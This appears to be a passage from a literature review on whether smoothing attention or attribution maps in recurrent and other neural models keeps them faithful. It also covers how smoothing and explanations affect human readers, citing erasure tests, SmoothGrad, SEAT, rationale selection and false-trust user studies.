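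Several studies come close to measuring both the smoothness and the faithfulness of attention in recurrent models. Niculae and Blondel built total variation into the attention function of recurrent models but judged the explanations only by example heat maps. Raghavan and colleagues found that smoothed attention agreed with SHAP, but they studied a transformer. Tutek and Šnajder tested how strongly LSTM predictions depend on attention, but their regularisers act on hidden states. The survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) describes training losses meant to make attention faithful, and its main example also penalises similarity between hidden states.

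The experiment closest in design, *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021), studied sparsity. It varied how sparse the attention was in BiLSTM and transformer classifiers and compared the weights with gradient-based importance. Attention correlated more strongly with the importance of the hidden states than with that of the inputs. As attention became sparser, importance spread over more of the inputs, so making the weights sparse did not make the influence of the inputs sparse. An equivalent experiment for smoothness would test whether the importance of the inputs also becomes smoother as the penalty gets stronger.

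*Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (2024) trained a graph network with five settings each of weight decay and dropout, two regularisers commonly used to limit overfitting. The faithfulness of the network's attention hardly changed.

The erasure part of the missing test could follow *CVTA*, which erases the weights of the three least attended variables as well as the three most attended, and computes a 95% confidence interval for the mean change in squared error. A test of smoothness would also need random runs of positions as a baseline and several trained models of each kind.

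### Smoothing attributions on motion-sensor data

*Regularizing Temporal Explanations in Dynamic Neural Networks* (Navakauskas and Dumpis, 2026) reports the closest experiment that measures both smoothness and faithfulness. It smooths attributions instead of attention weights, and its network has neither attention nor recurrence. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of a fixed number of recent readings. The network distinguishes sit-ups, walking and climbing stairs from 100 timesteps of six-channel smartphone accelerometer and gyroscope data.

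They trained the network 30 times with each of four objectives. One is cross-entropy alone, and the other three add a penalty on the attributions for the correct class:

- **LRP-TV** is the total variation of attributions from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the network and divides it among the inputs according to their contributions.
- **IG-TV** is the total variation of integrated gradients.
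- **TRSI**, short for Temporal Relevance Smoothness Index, uses the LRP attributions too, but first adds up their absolute values over the six channels. If $r_t$ is the sum at timestep $t$, the penalty is

$$\Omega_{\mathrm{TRSI}} = \frac{\mathrm{sd}\big(|r_t - r_{t-1}|\big)}{\mathrm{mean}(r_t)}$$

Dividing by the mean stops the network from reducing the penalty simply by shrinking all its attributions. However, the numerator measures how unequal the steps are, not their size. Attributions that alternate between 1 and 3 have a penalty of zero because every step is 2. In practice, TRSI still reduced total variation the most.

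| Objective | Total variation (×1,000) | Mean accuracy (%) | Median accuracy (%) | Runs below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy alone | 0.728 | 93.49 | 93.44 | 0 of 30 |
| IG-TV | 0.661 | 93.26 | 93.34 | 0 of 30 |
| LRP-TV | 0.672 | 86.16 | 92.93 | 8 of 30 |
| TRSI | 0.477 | 91.08 | 93.04 | 2 of 30 |

TRSI lowered mean total variation by 34.5%, and the difference from each of the other objectives was significant (p < 0.001). The comparison somewhat favours TRSI, because Navakauskas and Dumpis measured the total variation of the summed attributions, which TRSI penalises directly, while the other two penalties act on each channel separately.

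The penalties on LRP attributions also made training less reliable. The worst LRP-TV run reached only 53.87% accuracy. Navakauskas and Dumpis suggest that LRP attributions can change sharply as the network learns, especially where the method divides by numbers close to zero.

To test faithfulness, they set all six channels to zero at either the 20% of timesteps with the highest attribution or a random 20%. The table shows the mean accuracy over 30 runs.

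| Objective | Top timesteps masked (%) | Random timesteps masked (%) | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy alone | 80.53 | 92.43 | 11.90 |
| IG-TV | 77.73 | 91.84 | 14.11 |
| LRP-TV | 76.42 | 83.80 | 7.39 |
| TRSI | 79.18 | 89.23 | 10.05 |

The experiment by Navakauskas and Dumpis provides no evidence that smoothing made the attributions more faithful. They emphasise the gap of 10.05 points for TRSI as behavioural support for the smoother explanations. This gap shows that the smoothed attributions pick out timesteps that matter more than random ones, but the unregularised network's attributions did this too, with a slightly larger gap of 11.90 points.

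The failed runs are unlikely to explain the smaller gap. Even if the gap were zero in both failed TRSI runs, the other 28 would average only 10.8 points. Under the same assumption, the 22 successful LRP-TV runs would average 10.1. However, Navakauskas and Dumpis do not report how much the gap varied from run to run, so a difference of 1.85 points could be due to chance.

The smaller gap does not prove that the attributions became less faithful, either. The TRSI network kept an accuracy of 87.72% under white noise as large as the signal's variation, compared with 83.51% for the unregularised network. Navakauskas and Dumpis think that the TRSI network relies on information from a wider part of the window. Such a network could lose less accuracy when its top timesteps are masked, even if its attributions rank the timesteps correctly.

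IG-TV had the largest gap, but its timesteps were ranked by integrated gradients, while those of the other networks were ranked by LRP. The larger gap could come from the penalty or from the ranking method. Ranking the unregularised network's timesteps by integrated gradients would separate their effects.

A result about smoothing attributions would not carry over directly to attention. An attribution depends on the whole path from input to output, so a network can smooth its attributions only by changing how it responds to its inputs. An LSTM, however, can smooth its attention weights while its hidden states compensate for the change. Navakauskas and Dumpis leave LSTMs and GRUs to future work.

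### When averaging improves faithfulness

Research on attributions for image classifiers gives a more precise account of when smoothing helps. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define two measures. Let $\Phi(x)$ be the vector of importance scores for input $x$, and let $I$ be a random change subtracted from the input. Then

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^\top \Phi(x) - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$
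$$\text{max-sensitivity} = \max_{\lVert y - x\rVert \le r} \lVert \Phi(y) - \Phi(x) \rVert$$

Infidelity compares the change in output that the explanation predicts with the change that actually occurs. Max-sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation when the input moves by at most $r$, so a higher value means a less stable explanation. An explanation that is the same for every input has a max-sensitivity of zero, the best possible value, but gives no information about the model.

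Yeh and colleagues study SmoothGrad, which averages the explanations of many noisy copies of an input. They illustrate its benefit with a function of two numbers, $a$ and $b$, whose gradient keeps switching between (1, 0) and (0, 1). At $a = 20$ and $b = 11.9$ the gradient is (1, 0), which implies that $b$ has no effect. But this gradient is accurate only for tiny changes, and raising $b$ by 4 raises the output from 16 to 18. The gradient averaged over a wide area is about (0.5, 0.5), which correctly predicts this rise.

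They also prove an upper limit on the infidelity of a smoothed explanation. It is at most

$$\frac{C_2}{1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}}$$

times the average infidelity of the original explanations nearby. $C_1$ is small if the model responds to the same perturbation in much the same way at neighbouring inputs, relative to the errors of the explanations. $C_2$ is small if those errors point in different directions and cancel out. With $C_1 = 0.01$ and $C_2 = 0.5$, the factor is 0.625, so averaging is sure to help. With $C_1 = 0.04$ and $C_2 = 0.8$, it is 1.33, and the theorem guarantees nothing.

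In the experiments, the benefit of SmoothGrad depended heavily on the data. For plain gradients on handwritten digits, it lowered max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. On ImageNet photographs, max-sensitivity fell from 1.16 to 0.59, but infidelity fell only from 0.25 to 0.24. On the small colour images of CIFAR-10, infidelity fell from 15.99 to 13.94, while max-sensitivity stayed at 1.15.

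When Yeh and colleagues averaged explanations over a wider range of noise on the digits, max-sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell at first and then gradually rose, so the most stable explanations were not the most faithful.

These results concern averaging across similar inputs, which can leave smoothness across positions unchanged. For example, the linear model $f(x) = 3x_1 + x_2$ has a gradient of (3, 1) everywhere, so SmoothGrad leaves the gradient unchanged, with an infidelity of zero. Smoothing across the two positions would change the gradient to (2, 2), which predicts that the output drops by 2 when $x_1$ falls by 1, but the output actually drops by 3.

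Yeh and colleagues also compared an ordinary digit classifier with one trained to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to its inputs. The infidelity of gradients was 2.42 for the ordinary classifier and 0.36 for the robust one. This suggests that training can make explanations both more stable and more faithful, but raw infidelity is hard to compare between models. Halving a model's output scores also halves its gradients, which cuts infidelity to a quarter without improving the explanation. A comparison of LSTMs trained with and without a smoothness penalty would need to divide each model's infidelity by the average squared change in its output.

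### Treating smoothness as a separate goal

Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, give stability and smoothness across positions separate terms. For a fixed model $f$ and a set of inputs $x_n$, they choose the explanations $E_n$ that minimise

$$\sum_n \lVert E_n - \nabla f(x_n)\rVert^2 + \lambda_R \sum_{n,m} S_{nm}\lVert E_n - E_m\rVert^2 + \lambda_S \sum_n \sum_{d,k} \tilde S_{dk}\,(E_{n,d} - E_{n,k})^2$$

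The first term is their measure of unfaithfulness, the distance from the gradient. The second penalises differences between the explanations of similar inputs, and the third penalises differences between similar positions $d$ and $k$ within one explanation. If $\tilde S_{dk}$ is zero except for adjacent positions, the third term is the squared-difference penalty, applied to the explanation instead of the attention weights.

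The first and third terms can conflict. Suppose the gradient over three positions is 0, 1, 0. If we drop the second term, weight the other two equally and count each adjacent pair once, the best explanation is 0.25, 0.5, 0.25. Compared with the gradient itself, this explanation lowers the sum of squared differences between neighbours from 2 to 0.125 but raises the squared distance from the gradient from 0 to 0.375.

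Tadesse and colleagues state that no explanation can be best on all the properties they consider at once unless the model is linear. Linearity removes the conflict between faithfulness and stability, because the gradient is the same for every input, but faithfulness can still conflict with smoothness across positions. For example, the linear model $3x_1 + x_2$ has the uneven gradient (3, 1). A linear model's gradient is perfectly smooth only if all its coefficients are equal.

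They also found that SmoothGrad can make an explanation less faithful without making it more stable. One of their test functions is the sum of the cubes of the inputs, so its gradient at position $d$ is $3x_d^2$. Averaging over noise with standard deviation $\delta$ turns this into $3x_d^2 + 3\delta^2$. Every score rises by the same amount, so the differences between inputs and between positions stay the same, while the distance from the gradient grows. Similarly, in their example with a photograph, SmoothGrad changed the balance between faithfulness and stability but did not improve smoothness across the image. Their main numerical experiments cover faithfulness, stability and complexity, so the evidence on smoothness across positions comes mainly from the definitions and a few images.

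Smoothing improved faithfulness for Yeh and colleagues, but it can only reduce faithfulness in the formula above because Tadesse and colleagues define faithfulness as closeness to the gradient. Yeh and colleagues' measure, infidelity, tests predictions about larger changes to the input, for which the exact gradient may be a poor guide. A claim that smoothing harms or helps faithfulness therefore needs to specify the size of the input changes whose effects the explanation is supposed to predict.

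### Smoothness measured by frequency

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, measure roughness by splitting an attribution map into waves of different frequencies. Abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels need high frequencies. If $S(\omega)$ is the share of the map's power at frequency $\omega$, its expected frequency is

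$$\mathrm{EF} = \int \omega\, S(\omega)\, d\omega$$

A lower value means a smoother map. They treat a method such as SmoothGrad as explaining a smoother substitute $\tilde f$ instead of the original model $f$. They define the explanation gap as the squared difference between the two models' gradients, summed over the data. Because the substitute is usually unavailable, they estimate the gap by the absolute change in expected frequency from the plain gradient map.

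The table gives results for two convolutional networks trained on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. One uses ReLU, a common activation function with a sharp bend at zero, and the other uses a rounded version of it.

| Method | Sharp activation: EF | Sharp activation: gap | Rounded activation: EF | Rounded activation: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
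| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |

SmoothGrad makes the first network's map smoother but produces a gap of 0.104. Training a network with the rounded activation gives an even smoother map with no gap. Mehrpanah and colleagues conclude that changing the network can produce smoother explanations without making them less faithful. They stopped training at a set validation accuracy for each dataset, so a large difference in accuracy is unlikely to explain the result.

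The plain gradient's gap is always zero, however, because the estimated gap is the difference from the plain gradient, so the zeros are not a finding. The trade-off is also partly built into the estimate. In the first network, expected frequency and gap add up to 0.390 for both smoothing methods, because any reduction in expected frequency increases the gap by the same amount. A method that removed only misleading noise would get the same gap as one that removed real detail.

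The estimate also doesn't depend on where the map places importance. Moving a highlighted region from timesteps 10–20 to timesteps 60–70 would leave the expected frequency essentially unchanged. Mehrpanah and colleagues list this invariance to shifts as an advantage, but if the estimate were applied to attention, it could measure only how smooth a map is and could not detect attention in the wrong place.

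The rounded network is nevertheless the closest parallel to training with a smoothness penalty, since both change the model. Its gradient is smooth because the network itself responds more smoothly, and it is still that network's true gradient. Smoothed attention weights are not guaranteed to reflect their model's behavior in the same way, because an attention weight does not by itself measure an effect on the output.

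### Smoothing the plot and smoothing the model

A researcher who only wants a cleaner heat map can smooth it after training. Snellman (2026) does this in *Nonlinear Dynamic Factor Analysis With a Transformer Network* for a transformer that estimates an index of economic activity. An exponential smoother replaces each variable's share of the attention in each period with 10% of its current value plus 90% of the previous smoothed value. This makes the long-term trends easier to see.

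The smoother also delays and weakens sudden changes. If a variable's share jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, the smoothed curve reaches only 0.52 by the seventh period. This delay matters because Snellman uses abrupt shifts in attention to detect changes of economic regime. He suggests smoothing in both directions and averaging the results, which would remove the delay but not the blurring. But he leaves the plots unsmoothed because smoothing loses local patterns and changes in volatility.

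Smoothing only the plot does not change the model's predictions, but the plot no longer shows the weights the model used. If the weights are 0, 1, 0 and the plot shows 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, half of the displayed attention belongs to hidden states that contributed nothing to the context vector. After training the model with a smoothness penalty, the plot shows the weights the model used, but the model is a different one and may rely on different evidence.

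A smoothed plot is also much easier to test. The raw and smoothed maps describe the same model, so a researcher can run the same erasure test on both without differences between trained models affecting the comparison. The researcher can also put the smoothed weights back into the model. If the predictions hardly change, the smoothed map may be a reasonable summary of attention over similar hidden states, whose individual weights are ambiguous. If the predictions change a lot, smoothing has removed differences between weights that affected them.

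A smoothness penalty can also shape an explanation without retraining the model. *Interpretable Self-Attention Temporal Reasoning for Driving Behavior Understanding* (2019) searches for a mask that shows which parts of a driving video matter to a trained model. The search perturbs the video, using total variation to keep the mask smooth across pixels and successive frames and an L1 term to keep it small. The L1 term works here because the mask's values, unlike softmax weights, do not have to sum to one. Because the search also depends on the model's output, it can balance smoothness against measured effects, which smoothing a finished plot cannot do.

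### Stable attention is not smooth attention

The work that comes closest to regularising recurrent attention for faithfulness is SEAT, by Hu and colleagues, but it seeks stability instead of smoothness across positions. They replace the ordinary attention weights $w$ with new weights $\tilde w$ that should meet three conditions. The predictions should stay close to the original ones, the positions with the highest weights should largely stay the same, and small changes to the new weights should hardly affect the prediction. The training objective combines the three:

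$$\min_{\tilde w}\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[ D_1\big(y(x,\tilde w), y(x,w)\big) + \lambda_2\, L_{\text{top-}k}(w,\tilde w) + \lambda_1 \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le R} D_2\big(y(x,\tilde w), y(x,\tilde w+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

Here $y(x, w)$ is the prediction for input $x$ with attention weights $w$, $D_1$ and $D_2$ measure differences between predictions, and $L_{\text{top-}k}$ measures differences at the $k$ positions with the highest weights. No term compares neighbouring positions, so shuffling the hidden states together with their weights, after the encoder has computed them, would leave the objective unchanged, though it would usually change total variation a great deal. SEAT can therefore produce jagged attention, and will tend to do so if the original attention was jagged, because it preserves the highest-weighted positions.

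Hu and colleagues tested SEAT on plain recurrent networks, BiLSTMs and the transformer BERT. When they slightly altered the word embeddings for the BiLSTM on SST, the average divergence between the original and new attention weights was 0.027 with ordinary attention and about 0.00000002 with SEAT. Their measure of prediction change fell from 18.64 to 0.78 with SEAT, while the F1 score fell only slightly, from 0.809 to 0.802. They also varied the random seed and replaced words with synonyms, and they report that SEAT was the most stable method throughout.

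The SEAT paper concludes that greater stability makes SEAT a more faithful explanation. *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (2023) goes further by making stability part of its definition of faithful attention: the highest-weighted positions must stay largely the same when the input changes slightly. But stability alone cannot establish faithfulness, since a map that stays the same for every input is perfectly stable. SEAT's first two conditions, which keep it close to ordinary attention, rule out such a map only if ordinary attention was informative. If ordinary attention highlights the wrong positions, SEAT will tend to preserve them.

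The third condition also conflicts with other views of what makes attention trustworthy. Jain and Wallace criticized attention because predictions barely changed when they altered the weights, and Tutek and Šnajder treated larger changes in predictions as a sign of interpretability, whereas SEAT rewards predictions that barely change. A model could satisfy both standards because the perturbations in SEAT are small and those of the other researchers were large, but SEAT's training objective does not ensure that large changes to the weights affect predictions.

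Hu and colleagues also ran erasure tests and report that SEAT outperformed the alternatives on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. These results are more relevant to faithfulness than the stability results, although raw erasure scores also depend on the model. On IMDb, for example, ordinary attention scored 0.004 on comprehensiveness, while a model trained on adversarially altered word embeddings scored 2.899. On SST, the two scored 5.744 and 5.280. A gap so large on one dataset and so small on the other is hard to attribute to the quality of the attention maps alone.

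## Whether people read smoother attention better

No published study appears to have tested people on smoothed LSTM attention over words or timesteps. The nearest evidence comes from smoothed attention over images, from text classifiers that must select whole phrases, and from experiments with highlighted text. These studies measure whether people prefer an explanation, whether it matches evidence that people marked, or whether it helps people predict an output or notice an error. The first two outcomes are forms of plausibility, and only the third shows that people can use the explanation.

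### Ratings of smoothed attention over images

The closest study is *Sparse and Structured Visual Attention*, which tested an LSTM that writes captions for photographs. For each word, the model spreads its attention over an 8-by-8 grid of image cells. The study compared versions using softmax, sparsemax, and TVmax, the two-dimensional relative of fusedmax. Six people used a 1-to-5 scale to rate the captions of 100 images and how relevant the attended areas were to each caption's content words.

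| Average rating | Softmax | Sparsemax | TVmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption quality | 3.50 | 3.71 | 3.87 |
| Relevance of attention | 3.38 | 3.89 | 4.10 |

TVmax got the best ratings, but sparsemax, which doesn't smooth, already achieved 0.51 of TVmax's 0.72-point lead in relevance. Smoothing accounts for at most the other 0.21, and the paper doesn't report the spread of the ratings. The three models also wrote different captions, so the raters were judging attention for different words, and a better caption may have made its attention map look more sensible.

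These ratings measure preference, since nobody had to predict a caption or find a mistake from the maps. The weights also multiply features that a convolutional network extracted from the image, not the hidden states of a recurrent network, so the result is weak evidence about maps over an LSTM's timesteps. Mohankumar and colleagues asked people about LSTM attention over words, but they had spread the hidden states apart instead of smoothing the weights.

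Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, recorded human attention more directly. They showed people a blurred image with a question and let them sharpen the regions they needed to answer it. The attention models of the time did not seem to attend to the same regions as people. Recordings like these can be compared numerically with a model's attention, but people sharpen whole regions, so a smooth model map could match the human maps better simply because both are contiguous.

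### Agreement with words that people marked

For recurrent text classifiers, Nguyen and colleagues made the most relevant comparison between attention and the words that people marked. They start from the view that attention in recurrent encoders is spread over too many words to resemble human reasoning. Besides the entropy penalty, they tried two other additions to the training loss of a BiLSTM. One pulls attention towards a heuristic map that favours nouns, verbs and adjectives, and the other towards the words that people marked. They scored agreement by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if every marked word gets more attention than every unmarked one.

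Human supervision brought attention closer to the annotators' marks on all three datasets. On e-SNLI, the sentence-pair dataset, it also made the classifier less accurate. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the annotation instructions, which led annotators to leave out words that the two sentences share. The attention map that best matches the annotators' marks can therefore give too little weight to words the model may need to compare the sentences.

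The heuristic map itself scored 0.655 on restaurant reviews and 0.522 on social media posts labelled for hate speech. Models trained to follow it converged to about the same scores, and on the restaurant reviews they did better than models trained with human supervision. For these two datasets, however, the heuristic weights each word by how often annotators marked it, so it still relies on human annotation.

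A moderate entropy penalty had brought attention closer to the marks, but Nguyen and colleagues found no gain from it on the restaurant reviews when they compared networks of different depths. Depth mattered more than any of the three additions, and agreement with the marks fell as the number of BiLSTM layers increased from one to three and five.

Concentrating attention on the marked words can conflict with smoothing it. In e-SNLI, about 73% of the marked words are nouns, verbs or adjectives, and short function words often separate them. Suppose the evidence in "Two children are on a rug." is "children" and "rug". The sentence has seven positions, including the full stop. Weights of 0.5 on each of the two words have a normalised entropy of 0.36 and a total variation of 2. Equal weights on every word from "children" to "rug" have an entropy of 0.83 and a total variation of 0.4. The entropy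 penalty is therefore lower for the two words alone, while the total variation penalty is lower for the full run, which puts 60% of the attention on "are on a".

Human marks are also an imperfect standard. In *LiTEx* (2025), two new annotators marked 201 e-SNLI items after reading the original explanations. Their marks had an overlap of 0.889 with each other but only 0.659 and 0.712 with the original marks, where overlap is the number of words marked in both sets divided by the number marked in either. A model that scores below 1 may therefore match one set of annotators as well as other people do.

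People's marks also tend to come in runs. *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length* (2026) studied web documents that at least 12 readers had highlighted. Of the most frequently marked sentences, 54.9% had a marked neighbour, compared with 25.3% under random placement. This is partly because highlighting a paragraph marks every sentence in it. A test of whether attention agrees with such marks therefore needs the same baseline of random runs as an erasure test.

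### Selecting phrases

Research on rationales has used a smoothness penalty for readability since 2016. A rationale is a piece of the input that a model selects and then uses alone to make its prediction. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained one recurrent network to select words and another to predict from only those words. If $z_t$ is 1 for a selected word and 0 for any other, the penalty is

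$$\Omega(z) = \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

Unlike an L1 term on softmax weights, the first term limits the number of words. The second term is total variation, which favours phrases. Four isolated words in the middle of a text have a total variation of 8, while a four-word phrase there has 2.

In their main experiment, Lei and colleagues set $\lambda_2 = 2\lambda_1$. At that ratio, closing a gap between two selected words lowers the penalty by $4\lambda_1$, but each word selected to fill the gap raises it by $\lambda_1$. The penalty therefore favours filling gaps of up to three words, even when the words in them are irrelevant, unless this makes the prediction worse.

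Lei and colleagues tested the rationales on beer reviews in which people had labelled the sentences that discuss the beer's appearance, smell or palate. Between 80% and 96% of the selected words fell in the right sentences, compared with 65% to 88% of the words with the highest weights in an attention model. This score measures agreement with human labels, and only roughly, because any word in the right sentence counts as correct. It may also favour contiguous selections, because a phrase usually lies within a single sentence. Lei and colleagues do not report beer-review results without the adjacency term, and they did not test readers.

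*Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) describes penalties on length and on gaps as standard in later models that select words, whether by random sampling or by a continuous approximation.

### Whether phrases help readers

The best evidence on readability comes from *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020). Its method, FRESH, scores words by attention or gradients in one model, extracts either the highest-scoring words or the highest-scoring continuous span, and trains a second model on the extracted text alone. When words were scored by attention, the second model's F1 with a continuous span was within 0.03 of its F1 with scattered words on all five datasets.

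They then showed people the extracted text with the rest hidden. People judged whether a film review was positive in one task, and whether an answer to a question about a passage was true in the other, MultiRC. Three people saw each of 100 examples per condition, and rated their confidence from 1 to 4 and the ease of reading from 1 to 5. Each cell below gives the result for continuous text first and scattered words second.

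| Task and source of the text | Accuracy | Confidence | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films, random | 0.84, 0.65 | 3.18, 2.09 | 3.80, 2.07 |
| Films, Lei and colleagues' method | 0.88, 0.84 | 3.39, 2.97 | 4.17, 2.90 |
| Films, FRESH | 0.92, 0.87 | 3.31, 3.23 | 3.88, 3.63 |
| MultiRC, random | 0.65, 0.58 | 2.85, 2.56 | 3.49, 2.39 |
| MultiRC, Lei and colleagues' method | 0.57, 0.66 | 2.90, 2.45 | 3.63, 2.19 |
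| MultiRC, FRESH | 0.69, 0.65 | 2.78, 2.60 | 3.68, 2.50 |

Continuous text was easier to read and raised confidence in all six comparisons, and it raised accuracy in five. In the sixth, which used Lei and colleagues' method on MultiRC, continuous rationales were much easier to read and made people more confident, but accuracy fell from 0.66 to 0.57. Although a drop of that size could be chance with 100 examples, there is no sign that the extra confidence was justified.

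Random continuous text from film reviews scored 3.80 for readability, almost the same as the 3.82 for evidence people had marked. The rating therefore reflects whether the words form normal sentences and doesn't measure whether they are the right words.

The benefit may be smaller for attention maps. A heat map normally leaves the whole text visible, so a reader can see the words around a highlighted one even if those words are unshaded. Also, Jain and colleagues measured whether people gave the correct label, not whether they could predict the model's label when the model was wrong.

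Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, tested length instead of continuity, with the same adjacency penalty in their model at every length. They asked 110 people to guess the sentiment of film reviews from 10% to 50% of the words. At 10%, accuracy was 0.61 with the model's rationales and 0.63 with random text of the same length and a similar number of separate pieces. At greater lengths the rationales did better than random text, and the benefit levelled off at around 40%.

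So a very sparse map may be hard to use even when the model's prediction depends only on the selected words. But Shen and colleagues used only reviews that the model had classified correctly, so people could succeed by understanding the review without learning anything about the model. The study also provides no evidence that smoothing helped, because no group saw rationales from a model without the adjacency penalty.

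### Signals and single words

Zeng and colleagues argued that a movement such as walking calls for continuous attention, while a single word can carry the sentiment of a sentence. The first point clearly applies to a synthetic dataset in *TimeX++* (2024), where rising and falling stretches of a signal determine its class. A single reading of 0.7 could come from a rising or a falling stretch, so a map that marks one timestep does not show a person what distinguishes the classes. In one of Lei and colleagues' beer reviews, by contrast, the writer "thought it was delicious", and a person can tell the verdict from "delicious" alone.

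But the distinction between signals and text is too simple, because evidence in text can also span several words. In the same review, the evidence for the beer's appearance is the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". Shen and colleagues give the example of a model that selects "life-affirming" without the "not" before it, which reverses the meaning. Signals can also contain brief decisive events. A disturbance lasting 50 milliseconds covers five readings at 100 readings a second, but at most one at ten readings a second. Whether smoothing suits the evidence therefore depends on how many positions the evidence covers, and for the same event that number can change with the sampling rate.

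The way attention is displayed gives a separate reason to smooth it for signals. A reader can understand a single highlighted word because it has meaning on its own, but has to look at the surrounding curve to make sense of one highlighted reading among hundreds, which appears as a thin line on a plot. Shading the stretch that an LSTM's hidden state summarises would help the reader, but the smoothness penalty does not identify that stretch.

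### Tidy explanations and misplaced confidence

Jacovi and Goldberg extend their warning about plausible but unfaithful explanations in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020). They treat the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue, because an explainer may aim to persuade. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) applies the warning to language models that explain their own answers, and cites recent user studies in which people found the explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong.

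Two recent experiments measured this effect on people's decisions. In *HoT* (2025), short for highlighted chain of thought, a language model marks the key facts in a question and the places in its answer that refer to them. In the experiment, 63 students judged whether answers to arithmetic and reading questions were correct. One group saw the highlights and the other saw the same answers without them.

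In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 people answers to difficult science and mathematics problems that they probably couldn't solve themselves. Half the answers were wrong. Some people saw only the answer, while others also saw the model's reasoning trace (the text it generated before answering), a summary of that trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. The table shows how often people accepted right and wrong answers, calculated from the published accuracy figures.

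| Experiment and what people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| HoT: no highlights | 79% | 28% |
| HoT: highlights | 84% | 45% |
| Palod and colleagues: answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Palod and colleagues: argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Palod and colleagues: reasoning trace | 76% | 55% |
| Palod and colleagues: arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Highlights raised acceptance of wrong answers by 17 percentage points and of right answers by only 6. They also cut the average time per answer from 62 to 47 seconds. At these rates, highlights improve people's accuracy only if the model is right more than about 75% of the time. Even then, people miss more of the model's errors, which are usually what they are checking for.

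Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures are less clear, because people who saw the reasoning trace were just as accurate overall, at 60.4%, as those who saw the two-sided explanation. Compared with seeing the answer alone, seeing the trace led people to accept more answers, both right and wrong, while the two-sided explanation led them to accept fewer wrong ones. Each group had only 25 people, so differences of a few points are uncertain.

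In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on the AI used its explanations more often (r = 0.26) and the underlying evidence less often (r = −0.29), which fits this pattern. These correlations do not show that the explanations caused the reliance. One participant described the opposite order: "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

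The usual reply is that a faithful explanation is also of little use if nobody can read it. The rationale experiments support this. In both Jain and colleagues' and Shen and colleagues' models, the prediction depends only on the extracted words, whether or not they form phrases, but people found scattered words harder to read, and the shortest rationales helped them no more than random text. The time saved in the HoT experiment also matters to anyone who has to check hundreds of outputs.

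The reply justifies choosing the more readable of two equally faithful explanations, but not making an explanation more readable without checking its faithfulness, as is usually done with smoothed attention. The HoT and Palod experiments used language models and written answers, so the size of their effects may be different for heat maps. But they show that faster and more confident judgements can come with more undetected errors, which a preference rating would miss.

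### How to test smoothed attention on readers

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) uses a design that would work well for studying smoothed attention. People see a time series plot overlaid with a heat map and predict how a simulated AI will classify the series. They complete 20 training trials with feedback and 20 test trials without. Each of four groups sees heat maps with a different level of overlap (100%, 85%, 70% or 55%) with the region that determines the classification.

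A test of smoothing could vary smoothness and correctness independently by showing different groups smooth or jagged maps that highlight either the right or the wrong time steps. The trials should include series that the model misclassifies, since otherwise people can predict its output well by classifying the series themselves. If smoothness helped people predict the model's output only when the map was correct, that would be good evidence that it improves readability. If it raised their confidence just as much when the map was wrong, smoothness would be making an unfaithful explanation more persuasive.
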